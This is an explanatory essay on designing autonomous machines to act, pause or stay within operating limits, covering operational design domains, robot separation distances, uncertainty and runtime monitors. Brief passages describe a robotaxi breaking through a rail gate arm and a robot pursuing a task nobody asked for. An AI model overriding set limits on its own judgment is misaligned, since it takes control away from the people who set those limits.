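# Designing Autonomous Machines to Act When Needed, Pause When Uncertain and Stay Within Set Limits

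## Three demands on an autonomous machine and why they conflict

An autonomous machine pursues a goal without moment-to-moment human control, in conditions its designers could not fully foresee. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, inspection drones and some spacecraft. Such a machine must act in time when the situation calls for it, pause when it has too little information to act well, and stay within the conditions and limits people have set. Pausing here includes slowing, stopping, waiting for more data and asking a person. Each demand is easy to meet alone. For example, a machine that is left switched off stays within its limits, but it also fails to act when needed. Meeting all three together is difficult, especially with imperfect sensors and little time.

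### A robot at a crossing

In a hypothetical case that shows the conflict, a small delivery robot is waiting at the kerb on a wet evening. Its operator permits it to cross at this junction, at walking pace, and only on a green pedestrian signal. The signal is green, but the left of the camera image shows a pale smear, which may be a shop window reflected on the asphalt or the headlights of a van that will not stop. The robot can cross, wait, or send the picture to a remote assistant, a person who answers the robot's questions but does not drive it.

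Crossing is wrong if the smear in the camera image is a van. If it is a reflection, waiting will not help, because it will be there all evening and the next hundred images will look the same. The robot also blocks the dropped kerb while it waits, and an ambulance crew cannot get a stretcher past it. Asking the assistant can also fail, because the assistant sees the same smear on a screen and takes eight seconds to reply, by which time the road has changed and a "yes" is out of date.

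Asking for help also takes up people's attention. Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* puts Starship's fleet of delivery robots at 2,700. If each robot crossed fifty roads a day and called for help at one crossing in a hundred (both figures are assumptions), the fleet would make 1,350 calls a day. Sometimes asking works well. In Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*, a diplomat recalls freeing a robot that was stuck in snow and had asked for help in a synthesised voice. But the diplomat was standing beside the robot, could see the whole problem and was in no hurry.

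Obeying the limits can also conflict with acting in time. Suppose the ambulance crew arrives while the signal is red, and the robot can clear the kerb only by breaking a limit, either by crossing on red or by entering a cycle lane that its operator has put out of bounds.

A real crash in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 had several of these features. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a robot entered a crossing against a red light at about 6 p.m., a bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Starship, the robot's operator, blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights. Accounts differ on what the robot did next. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reported that it left before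 the police came. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship's telemetry showed that it moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Moving out of traffic after a collision is sensible, but the city's bus company pointed out that it may be an offence if the robot leaves without meeting the legal duties of a party to an accident.

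Computer scientists describe part of this conflict using the terms safety and liveness. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), a report on a June 2024 workshop of 30 participants, defines safety as "something bad never happens" and liveness as "something good will eventually happen". A robot that waits at the kerb forever satisfies safety but violates liveness. Even liveness is too weak for the ambulance crew, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

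### Autonomy, automation and the control loop

The robot's task differs from ordinary automation because it involves uncertainty. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals *G* under a set of uncertainties *U* if it can achieve every goal in *G* despite every uncertainty in *U*, without external intervention. If engineers had perfect knowledge of the system and its surroundings, they could program every move in advance, and the machine would have nothing to decide. An airport train on fixed rails comes fairly close to that condition, because little varies except the flow of passengers. A car in a city faces pedestrians, other drivers' lane changes, and weather that affects both its sensors and its braking distance.

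Antsaklis defines a level of autonomy as the measure of *G* multiplied by the measure of *U*. Since there is no agreed unit for measuring the surprises on a street, the product clearly ranks two machines only when one can do everything the other can and more. More importantly for design, Antsaklis notes in the same paper that the uncertainties may be so large that no control policy achieves the goals. The smear in the image, together with a short green signal, may be such a case. The designer then has to give up a goal, such as delivering the parcel on time, reduce the uncertainty, or accept outside help.

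In fixed automation, engineers anticipate variations and build in the responses beforehand. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a welding robot in a factory that engineers have shaped around it. The robot corrects its own movements from sensor readings, but feedback alone does not make a machine autonomous in their sense. Autonomous robots work with weaker assumptions about their surroundings and have to choose courses of action during operation.

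They do so in a loop that Gammelli and colleagues call See-Think-Act and other engineers call sense-decide-act. The machine turns sensor signals into a description of its surroundings, combines that description with earlier ones to estimate where it is and what is around it, chooses an action, and carries it out through its motors. The action changes what the sensors register next. If the delivery robot rolls thirty centimetres sideways, a reflection will shift in the image differently from a headlight.

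The stages run at different speeds. In the textbook's drone example, object detection handles about 30 images a second, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, the planner produces about ten plans a second, and the flight controller makes about 200 corrections a second. A decision therefore combines newer and older information. If the delivery robot's map also updated twice a second, it could be half a second old, and a van at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time.

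### Noise and ignorance

Whether waiting helps depends on the kind of uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the usual division by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can settle only the second, by checking a dictionary. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from noise in the process itself, which more data of the same sort will not remove, while uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from ignorance, which more data can remove. The difference may not matter for a machine that must answer at once, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it does when the machine can refuse or delay the decision, or act to learn more.

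At the crossing, noise is uncertainty about whether an approaching driver, who yields only sometimes, will yield this time. Ignorance is uncertainty that arises when an image-recognition model has trained on few pictures of wet roads at night, and more such pictures would improve the model.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows with a small counterexample that this division is too simple. A hidden fair coin has already landed. At location 0, where all the training data come from, every label is a fresh coin flip independent of the hidden coin. At location 1, the label is the hidden coin's result. Uncertainty about the label at location 1 is therefore ignorance of a fact, yet a million more observations from location 0 would leave it at exactly one bit, while a single observation from location 1 would reduce it to zero. Young therefore distinguishes noise,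 ignorance that more of the same data can remove, and ignorance that only data from a different source can remove.

Other authors make the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depend on what the designer can change. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats noise as irreducible only within a chosen model, since a richer model may explain part of it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) holds that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. These definitions concern model training, but the same reasoning applies to a robot collecting readings at a kerb. If glare hides the lane, more frames from the same camera at the same angle add almost nothing, as at Young's location 0. A microphone, a radar or a slightly different viewpoint might resolve the uncertainty at once. A pause is therefore useful only if it might bring new information before time runs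 out.

### False alarms and missed detections

However good its information, the robot must at some point decide whether it is certain enough to go or should hold. Engineers give the first part of this job to a monitor, a component that watches the machine or its surroundings and raises an alarm when a stated condition, here that the road is clear, is not met. A monitor can err by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by failing to raise one when something is (a missed detection).

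Suppose the monitor gives each image a score from 0 to 100 for the presence of a vehicle, and the robot holds whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 35 when the road is clear and on 65 when a vehicle is present, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the same for any monitor whose two curves overlap.

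| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 clear roads | Missed detections per 1,000 roads with a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 309 | 6 |
| 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 60 | 6 | 309 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 makes the robot fifty times less likely to miss a vehicle and fifty times more likely to stop when the road is clear. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error, because some clear roads score higher than some roads with a van on them. Better information reduces both. If a second sensor moved the centres of the curves to 30 and 70, a threshold of 50 would give 23 errors per 1,000 in each column.

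Error counts don't show how much harm each error does. Farrell and colleagues give an example of two road-sign errors that would each count as one misclassification. A car that misreads a give-way sign as a stop sign stops needlessly, but one that misreads it as a 30 mph limit may drive into other traffic.

A threshold also does little against confident mistakes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image-recognition network that gave a picture the wrong label, "stone wall", with 87.63% certainty. Starship's account of the Tallinn crash describes a misreading of the signal, not doubt about it. If the robot's software scored a red light as clearly green, a rule to pause when in doubt would not have been triggered.

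### When a stop is safe and when it is not

Machines also break, and the right response to a fault depends on whether the machine can safely do nothing. A fail-safe design makes a fault lead to a stop. In a typical lift, springs press the brake shut and an electric current holds it open, so a power cut stops the car, leaving the passengers stuck but safe. An aircraft in flight can't safely stop, so it needs a fail-operational design, one that keeps working after a fault. Airliners therefore carry more than one engine, duplicated flight computers and separate hydraulic systems, so that the crew can still fly to a runway after losing one of these.

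Farrell and colleagues use the term passive safety for a system that remains safe if it performs no actions. A lift is passively safe at every point in its shaft. The delivery robot is passively safe on most of the pavement but not during the few seconds it spends on the road, so the same camera failure requires it to stop in one place and keep moving in the other. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a case from November 2026 in which a robotaxi was stranded at a rail crossing with the gates down and the lights flashing. Obeying the barrier would have kept the car on the tracks. It reversed through a gate arm to clear them, damaging the barrier, and there was no report of a train hitting it.

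The driverless buses that began running in Tallinn in 2017 show what a stopping rule can leave out. In ERR's *No major incidents with driverless buses in first three days*, a city traffic official said that "if it has any doubts, it will come to a stop". But the same article noted that the bus could not yield to an emergency vehicle by itself. A person with a stop button and training to intervene if necessary rode along.

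### Why constraints make autonomy reliable

Most deployed autonomous systems avoid the hardest versions of these conflicts because their designers keep them out of places where the conflicts arise. Farrell and colleagues conclude that such systems are reliable only when their environment is bounded, they deal with few kinds of people, their functions are simplified, or the assumptions about their operation are controlled. Their clearest examples of success are robots in closed factories and warehouses, and they also describe a solar farm maintenance robot that works behind a fence. Their conclusion is a specialist judgement based on case studies, several of them research prototypes, and they did not count deployments. It is consistent with Antsaklis's definition, because a fence makes *U* smaller, so a machine that could not cope with a street may cope very well with a fenced field.

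The report treats such constraints as legitimate engineering and often as what makes a system safe enough to certify. Starship did something similar after the Tallinn crash. According to The Machine Record, it routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This removed one known hazard without requiring the robots to read the signal any better.

Constraints also have drawbacks. Farrell and colleagues warn that too many of them produce a system that is "safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous". Restricting a robot to permitted streets also does not prevent it from encountering unfamiliar or misleading sights there. People carrying umbrellas may be rare in the training data, and new kinds of street furniture appear after training has ended. A picture of a person on the side of a moving bus can lead a system to infer that a pedestrian is crossing.

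### The working parts

The robot at the kerb needs eight parts to reconcile the three demands. A written operating envelope sets out the outside conditions and machine states in which it may operate. Monitors check for doubtful images and departures from that envelope. A decision rule uses their output to determine whether the robot crosses, waits or asks a person. A safe stop brings the robot to a state that it can hold without unacceptable risk, and an emergency action is available for when standing still is the greater danger. Enforcement keeps the robot's commands within the limits during operation, if necessary by passing control to a simpler backup controller. A link to people supplies judgement that the robot lacks. Verification checks, before and after release, that the envelope matches what the robot can do and what the street contains. Software agents built on language models need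 equivalent parts, although they act by changing files and sending messages rather than by moving.

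## Specifying where and how a machine may operate

The delivery robot may cross at one junction, at walking pace and on a green signal. These limits form a small operating envelope. A car or a factory robot needs a much more detailed one, which engineers, regulators and software must all interpret in the same way. Road-vehicle engineers call the part that describes outside conditions the operational design domain (ODD). ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, gives them a common list of conditions and rules for combining them. It applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 on the usual scale of driving automation. A level 3 car drives itself within its ODD but may ask a person to take over, whereas a level 4 car doesn't need that person. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

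### What an ODD lists

ISO 34503 has three top-level classes: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is anything that stays in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because its location is fixed even though its state changes. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

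Each class is divided into narrower attributes. Scenery, for example, includes the drivable area, which is described by its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. The type may be a motorway, a local road, a parking space or a space that vehicles share with pedestrians. A developer who names a broad attribute includes everything under it, even what isn't mentioned, so writing "rainfall" commits the vehicle to driving in a cloudburst. If the vehicle can handle only light rain, the developer has to write that limit into the ODD. ISO's example defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm an hour.

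An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a vehicle can handle, which may differ from those it will meet. ISO calls the conditions in the place of deployment the target operational domain, and those around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain. A town that gets snow may buy a shuttle whose ODD excludes snow, in which case the operator needs a plan for snowy days. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the place of deployment. The vehicle therefore also needs a fallback, which is a way of reaching a safe state when it leaves its ODD.

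### The ODD as a set

The definition most engineers cite, from the standard SAE J3016, describes an ODD as the "operating conditions" for which a system is designed. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that it leaves "operating condition" itself undefined, and proposes a mathematical version. Let the attributes of the outside world be A₁ to Aₙ, and let each have a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is then every combination of values:

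OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A statement compares one attribute with one value, as in "road type = motorway". An ODD specification joins statements with "and" and "not", and the ODD is the subset of OD for which the specification is true. If there are three road types and pedestrians are either present or absent, OD has six members, and a specification requiring a motorway without pedestrians is true for only one of them. Software checks whether a car is inside its ODD by evaluating the specification with the current values.

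Software can do this only if the specification is in a format it can read. ASAM (2025), a standards body for the car industry, released version 1.0.0 of such a format, OpenODD, in April 2025. It consists of a data model with rules for including and excluding conditions. Developers can write the same ODD as a spreadsheet, in a language for test scenarios, or in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values, and translate between them. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) instead expresses ODDs in the configuration language Pkl, because developers want to keep their various formats while the ODD content stays consistent from design to assessment.

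*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates a machine-readable ODD from YAML into logic and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true or proves that none exist. The example is a parking assistant that works in spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, but not in spaces that are both slippery (a puddle or snow) and partly off the normal surface (on the shoulder or jutting into the lane). Given a 13-metre space on a curve, with snow, on the shoulder, the solver finds that the situation contradicts the ODD. The solver can also check the ODD alone for contradictions, which would mean the vehicle could never operate.

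Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against operational design domains (ODDs) with 6 and with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. Checking a situation against an ODD therefore takes little computation, but writing the right ODD and measuring the current conditions are harder.

### A small ODD for a shuttle bus

The following ODD for a driverless shuttle bus uses the layout of Rafie and colleagues, with invented numbers.

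```
allowed_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    area: hospital_loop
    road_type:
      - local_road
      - shared_space
    rainfall: < 2.5 mm/h
    light:
      - day
      - night
    speed: <= 40 km/h

wet_night_at_speed:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rainfall: > 0 mm/h
    light: night
    speed: > 20 km/h

shuttle_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - allowed_conditions
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - wet_night_at_speed
```

The bus may drive in light rain, at night, or at 40 km/h, and it may combine any two of these conditions but not all three. If rain, darkness and a speed above 20 km/h are each either present or absent, the operational design domain (ODD) contains seven of the eight possible combinations. A table with one range per attribute could not express this. To exclude the dangerous combination, the designer would have to ban driving in rain, ban driving at night, or limit the bus to 20 km/h even in dry daylight.

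Speed is the only one of the three conditions the bus controls, so the exclusion works as a conditional speed limit. ISO gives a similar example, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h on dry roads and 40 km/h in rain. When drizzle starts at night, the bus can slow down and continue to the hospital.

If the ODD limits a bus to 20 km/h in rain, a bus travelling at 35 km/h is outside its ODD as soon as the first drops fall. Braking gently at 1 metre per second squared, it takes about four seconds to slow to 20 km/h. The designer can write a short grace period into the ODD, since ISO permits time limits such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall", or have the bus slow down when rain is near.

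The 20 km/h limit also needs a justification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri derive such limits from what the sensors can detect. They take from R157, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a requirement that a car travelling at 130 km/h detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In a driving simulator, a camera detected a vehicle at 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night. The ODD of a camera-only car therefore cannot include night driving at 130 km/h. Adding a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, raised the night range to 193.4 metres, which would be enough.

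Two otherwise identical cars can have different operational design domains (ODDs) because one has an extra sensor. The figures come from a simulation without fog or rain and would need checking on a real road. Still, the method gives the designer a reason for each limit and shows which limits a better sensor would remove.

### Limits computed from the machine's state

A designer can set a limit such as "rainfall below 2.5 mm/h" once, before the bus leaves the depot. Other limits change from moment to moment, and the machine has to compute them. For example, German learner drivers are taught to keep a following distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* replaces this rule with a physical model that uses both vehicles' speeds, the response time and the available braking force. When the road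 becomes slippery, the available braking force falls and the required distance grows, so the gap may be too short even though neither car has changed speed. The following car then has to widen the gap. Whether it may carry on in the meantime depends on how long that takes and whether it could still stop if the car in front braked hard.

Industrial robots that share a floor with people have a more exact version of this limit, the protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot can no longer be sure of stopping before contact. The formula comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give it as:

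S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

Sₕ is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes. Unless sensors measure the person's speed, the designer assumes 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C, the intrusion distance, allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it. For flat scanning sensors, C is 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. Z_d and Zᵣ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

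*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* rewrites the formula's distance terms as speeds multiplied by times. For example, a robot arm moves towards a person at 1.0 metre per second and needs 0.4 seconds to brake. A laser scanner that detects objects of 40 millimetres gives a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. In the 0.6 seconds before the arm stops, the person walks 0.96 metres. The arm moves 0.20 metres before braking and, if it slows evenly, another 0.20 metres while braking. The second and third columns below replace the scanner with a camera that takes 0.2 seconds longer and locates people less exactly.

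| Term, in metres | Laser scanner | Camera, person within 4 m of it | Camera, person more than 5 m from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's walk (Sₕ) | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Robot's travel before braking (Sᵣ) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Robot's travel while braking (Sₛ) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Intrusion distance (C) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty about the person (Z_d) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty about the robot (Zᵣ) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
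| Total | 1.63 | 2.25 | 2.60 |

The speeds and times are invented, but the two larger values of Z_d come from measurements by Bricher and Müller, who compared a depth camera's estimates with those of a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a person's body. For methods that locate individual body parts, the depth error was about 15 centimetres at distances below 4 metres, and they found that beyond 5 metres a designer would have to allow for errors above half a metre. The table holds C constant to isolate the other effects, although Bricher and Müller drop it for a depth camera because Z_d already covers it.

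The slower reaction adds 0.52 metres to the clearance needed, and the poorer position estimate adds up to 0.45 metres. Together they increase the floor area that must be clear around a fixed point from about 8 to 21 square metres. In a small workshop, that increase may keep the robot waiting for most of the day.

The limit cannot be set from the current distance between person and robot alone, because, as *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out, that gap may shrink a great deal during braking. With the scanner above, person and arm can together cover 1.36 metres in the 0.6 seconds before the arm stops, which is more than a starting gap of 1.2 metres. The paper's method therefore uses the speeds of both to predict the smallest gap over the whole braking movement.

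A computed limit can also be gradual. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have an outer warning boundary and an inner protective one. The robot runs at full speed while a person is outside the warning boundary. Once the person crosses it, the robot slows in proportion to how far they have moved toward the protective boundary, so it runs at half speed when they are halfway there and stops when they reach it.

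Bricher and Müller tested the benefit of more detailed sensing with a robot that tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs beside it. The robot slowed according to which part of the worker's body was nearest. The best method shortened the robot's work cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. This was a feasibility study with one worker and one task, repeated ten times per method, and the system has no safety certification. In certain poses, one of the recognition methods did not detect the person at all. Z_d does not help in that case, because it widens the margin around an estimated position, and the system has no estimated position for a person it does not detect.

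The formula now has a firmer status because the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, makes ISO/TS 15066 part of its requirements. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) identified this change by comparing the new edition with the 2011 one. Part 1 of the standard excludes mobile platforms and service robots that deal with the public, so the standard does not cover the delivery robot at the kerb, although the same formula would apply to a pedestrian walking towards the robot.

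### Ships and weapons

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships uses the term operational envelope, which covers the ship's own capabilities and limits as well as the surrounding conditions, whereas ISO 34503 leaves the inside of the vehicle to an optional annex. The ship's own condition matters because a failed engine changes what it can safely attempt, and it may be days from a workshop. The code also includes fallback states for when the ship cannot stay within its envelope. A suitable fallback depends on where the ship is, since it can anchor in a sheltered bay but not in deep water, and holding position in a busy strait may endanger others. In 2025 the organization agreed on a timetable for adopting a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

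US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires such a weapon to complete its engagement within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version included the time limit but not the geographic one.

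An ODD depends on what a vehicle's designers built, and it stays the same from trip to trip. The directive's limits depend on what particular people intend on a particular occasion, so a weapon may be technically able to continue without being authorized to. The hospital shuttle could have a similar limit. A dispatcher might permit it to run until 10 p.m. on one evening only, for reasons unrelated to its sensors.

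### Ambiguous attributes

Precise notation does not guarantee a precise ODD. Shakeri's example, in ordinary English, allows a system to operate on motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", at up to 60 km/h. The formal version changes the pedestrian condition to "pedestrian present = false". If a driver gets out of a broken-down car on the motorway, an approaching car is inside the English ODD but outside the formal one, because pedestrians are prohibited there but one is present. The formal version also changes "up to" 60 km/h to "less than 60", which excludes a car travelling at exactly 60.

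Eichenseer and colleagues have a similar problem. Their simulation supports a ban on driving at 130 km/h at night with only a camera, but their rule, "The system shall not operate at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h", seems to ban every slower speed too, including those at which 135 metres of vision would be plenty. Even ISO 34503 is inconsistent about whether the target operational domain is wider than the ODD. It describes the target operational domain as often wider, but shortly afterwards it describes the ODD as the one expected to be wider.

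These examples are small and were written by people who understand the subject. Users of published driving software are often worse off. *Incorporating the Scenario-Based Framework Underpinned by Operational Design Domain (ODD)* (2025) reports that open-source driving systems lack clear ODD descriptions, so their users rely on subjective assumptions.

Ambiguity also makes it hard to tell whether a vehicle's training and test data cover its ODD. An ODD might include "lane markings", but images of fresh white lines give an engineer little information about worn or temporary ones. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini et al., 2025) presents a partly automated method for this problem, called FODSE. A language model that retrieves relevant documents before it answers first helps refine a vague attribute into a structured list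 of variants. A model that handles both text and images then searches the dataset for each variant.

On two widely used driving datasets, FODSE classified an extended set of lane-marking variants with up to 96.8% accuracy and road users with up to 97.8%, and experts judged that it reduced ambiguity. These are good results for a laborious job, but they cover only two attributes. Overall accuracy may also hide failures on rare variants. If temporary yellow lines appear in 1% of images, a classifier could miss every one and still score 99%. Finding a variant in the data also does not show that the car drives well when it encounters one.

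In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes a formal way to define coverage. The method represents each ODD as a set of scenarios, links each scenario to the recorded data that show it, and counts a scenario with too little data as a gap. The hospital shuttle's ODD permits driving on rainy nights below 20 km/h, so the method would reveal a gap if the dataset had plenty of rain and plenty of darkness but no rainy nights. The method also removes implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a motorway. This saves effort, but someone has to judge what is implausible and could exclude rare events that do happen, such as a driver entering a motorway the wrong way.

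### Conditions the machine cannot sense

The shuttle's ODD sets a limit of 2.5 mm of rain an hour, which a camera does not measure directly. The shuttle might estimate the rate from drops on its windscreen, or a dispatcher might read it from a weather radar. ISO requires developers to define attributes so that the vehicle can detect whether it is still within their limits, but the standard does not cover how the vehicle should monitor them.

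Shakeri gives the example of a car with no smoke detector. Its designer may leave smoke out of the ODD because the car cannot detect it. The designer of another car may leave smoke out because that car's sensors work well in it. The two ODDs look the same, although only the first car is in danger on a smoky road. It would be safer to list every condition that affects the machine, including those it cannot sense, and to name the person or outside service that will watch for the ones it cannot sense.

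Even when the machine can measure a condition, the measurement has some error. Shakeri treats this error as an open problem for ODDs. One possible answer is to allow for it explicitly, as the formula for factory robots does. If the shuttle's rain estimate may be wrong by 0.5 mm an hour, the bus should treat a reading of 2.0 as the limit. As with factory robots, the worse the sensor, the more often the bus will stop in conditions it could have handled.

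### Conditions nobody listed

The shuttle's ODD does not mention snow. In a plain logical formula, an attribute that never appears cannot make the result false, so the bus may drive through a blizzard. Shakeri calls this the permissive assumption, under which a specification permits all values of any attribute it omits. Under a restrictive default, anything unmentioned is outside the ODD. That would keep the bus out of the snow, but because the ODD does not mention wind either, it would also prevent the bus from operating in even a light breeze.

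*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machines, offers a compromise. Any attribute the developer does not list is outside the ODD, but listing one includes everything beneath it unless the developer narrows it. This keeps the list short, and the machine refuses to operate in conditions that fall under a forgotten attribute. However, a broad attribute can allow conditions the developer did not intend. For example, a developer who lists "weather" to allow for wind also allows hail.

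Both defaults work only on attributes that someone has put in the taxonomy. In a concept paper that preceded OpenODD, ASAM accepted that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. It defined an ODD as complete relative to a given list if the developer has placed every attribute on that list either inside or outside the ODD, so a complete ODD can still omit a condition that causes a crash.

The bright advertising that Starship partly blamed for the Tallinn crash may have been such a condition. ISO 34503 has a category for places that interfere with sensing, and its examples are urban canyons, overhead wires and dense foliage. Before the crash, a developer could have considered all of those examples without thinking of advertising. Developers may add their own attributes, so an operator could now add illuminated advertising near signals and exclude it.

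## Detecting uncertainty and departures from the envelope

If an operator excludes illuminated advertising near signals from the delivery robot's operational design domain (ODD), the robot still needs a monitor to detect when such a sign is in view. The monitor can compute its score from different measurements, which vary in the resources they require and the faults they miss, so a designer usually needs several.

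### Disagreement between sensors and between models

The simplest monitor compares two sensors that measure the same thing. If one speed sensor on the hospital shuttle gives 20 km/h and another gives 31, the gap is too large for ordinary measurement error. Two readings are enough to detect the conflict but not to identify which sensor is wrong. If a third sensor gives 20.5, the shuttle can use that middle value and ignore the outlier. Software that relies on a single sensor lacks this protection, which contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

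Comparing sensors fails when one cause affects them all. Two cameras facing the same low sun can produce the same wrong reading. A camera and a radar have fewer weaknesses in common, but their readings also differ more often for harmless reasons. For example, a metal drain cover may give a strong radar echo but appear flat in the camera image.

Engineers can compare models in the same way by training several networks, together called an ensemble, on one task from different random starting values. The networks tend to agree on inputs like their training images, but nothing in training makes them agree on other inputs. Suppose five networks put the probability that the smear at the crossing is a vehicle at 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.30, a wide spread that suggests the training data included too few similar images. If all five networks gave 0.5,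 the mean would be the same but there would be no spread, which would suggest noise in the data instead.

An ensemble misses errors that its members share. If no training image contained a lit advertising panel, all the networks in a five-network ensemble may mistake one for a green signal. Five networks also need about five times as much computing as one. Partly for this reason, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) left ensembles out of its tests of robot monitors.

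A single network's successive plans can also be compared with each other. Many robots run a learned controller, called a policy, that plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far two plans differ where they overlap. It divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work, and averages it over time, because an occasional change of plan is normal. An older method, STAC, draws many alternative plans at each step and compares their distributions. Xu and colleagues found that STAC took 1.45 seconds of computing per step with 256 plans, against about 0.04 seconds for their own score, so STAC is too slow for a robot that replans several times a second.

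A policy can also be consistently wrong. Seligmann and colleagues point out that their monitor may miss a robot that confidently stops, or one that smoothly carries out a task nobody asked for.

### Distance from the training data

Before a network gives an answer, it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. An engineer can run the training data through the network once, record the mean and spread of the features, and then measure how far each new image lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *d*. For new features *f*, a training mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, it is:

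d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

If the features vary independently, d² is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose the training images have a mean brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a mean sharpness of 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A new image with brightness 120 and sharpness 60 is one standard deviation away in brightness and two in sharpness, so d² = 1 + 4 = 5. The difference in sharpness adds more to d², although it is smaller in raw units, because sharpness varies less across the training images. Real networks have hundreds of features, and most have no such simple meaning.

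Seligmann and colleagues combine this distance with their comparison of plans and raise an alarm if either score is too high. On one model, the combination added 3 milliseconds to a 136-millisecond planning step. They tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy. The distance tended to give earlier alarms and did better when a robot kept repeating a useless action, while the comparison of plans did better when the robot moved jerkily.

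An unfamiliar input may be harmless. For example, a yellow umbrella may produce a large distance from familiar inputs even though the robot can cross safely. The robot may also misread a red light at a junction it passes every day, where the distance may be small. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces false alarms from harmless unfamiliar inputs by combining a score for unfamiliar observations with one for uncertainty in the planned actions. This would not help with the red light if the robot were both used to the scene and sure of its plan.

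### Measuring the conditions directly

A monitor can also measure the conditions in the ODD directly. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes such a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing. A separate, conventional program checks that the image is not too dark, too bright or too blurred, and that the training data cover the aircraft's situation. An engineer can easily trace an alarm from such a check to its cause.

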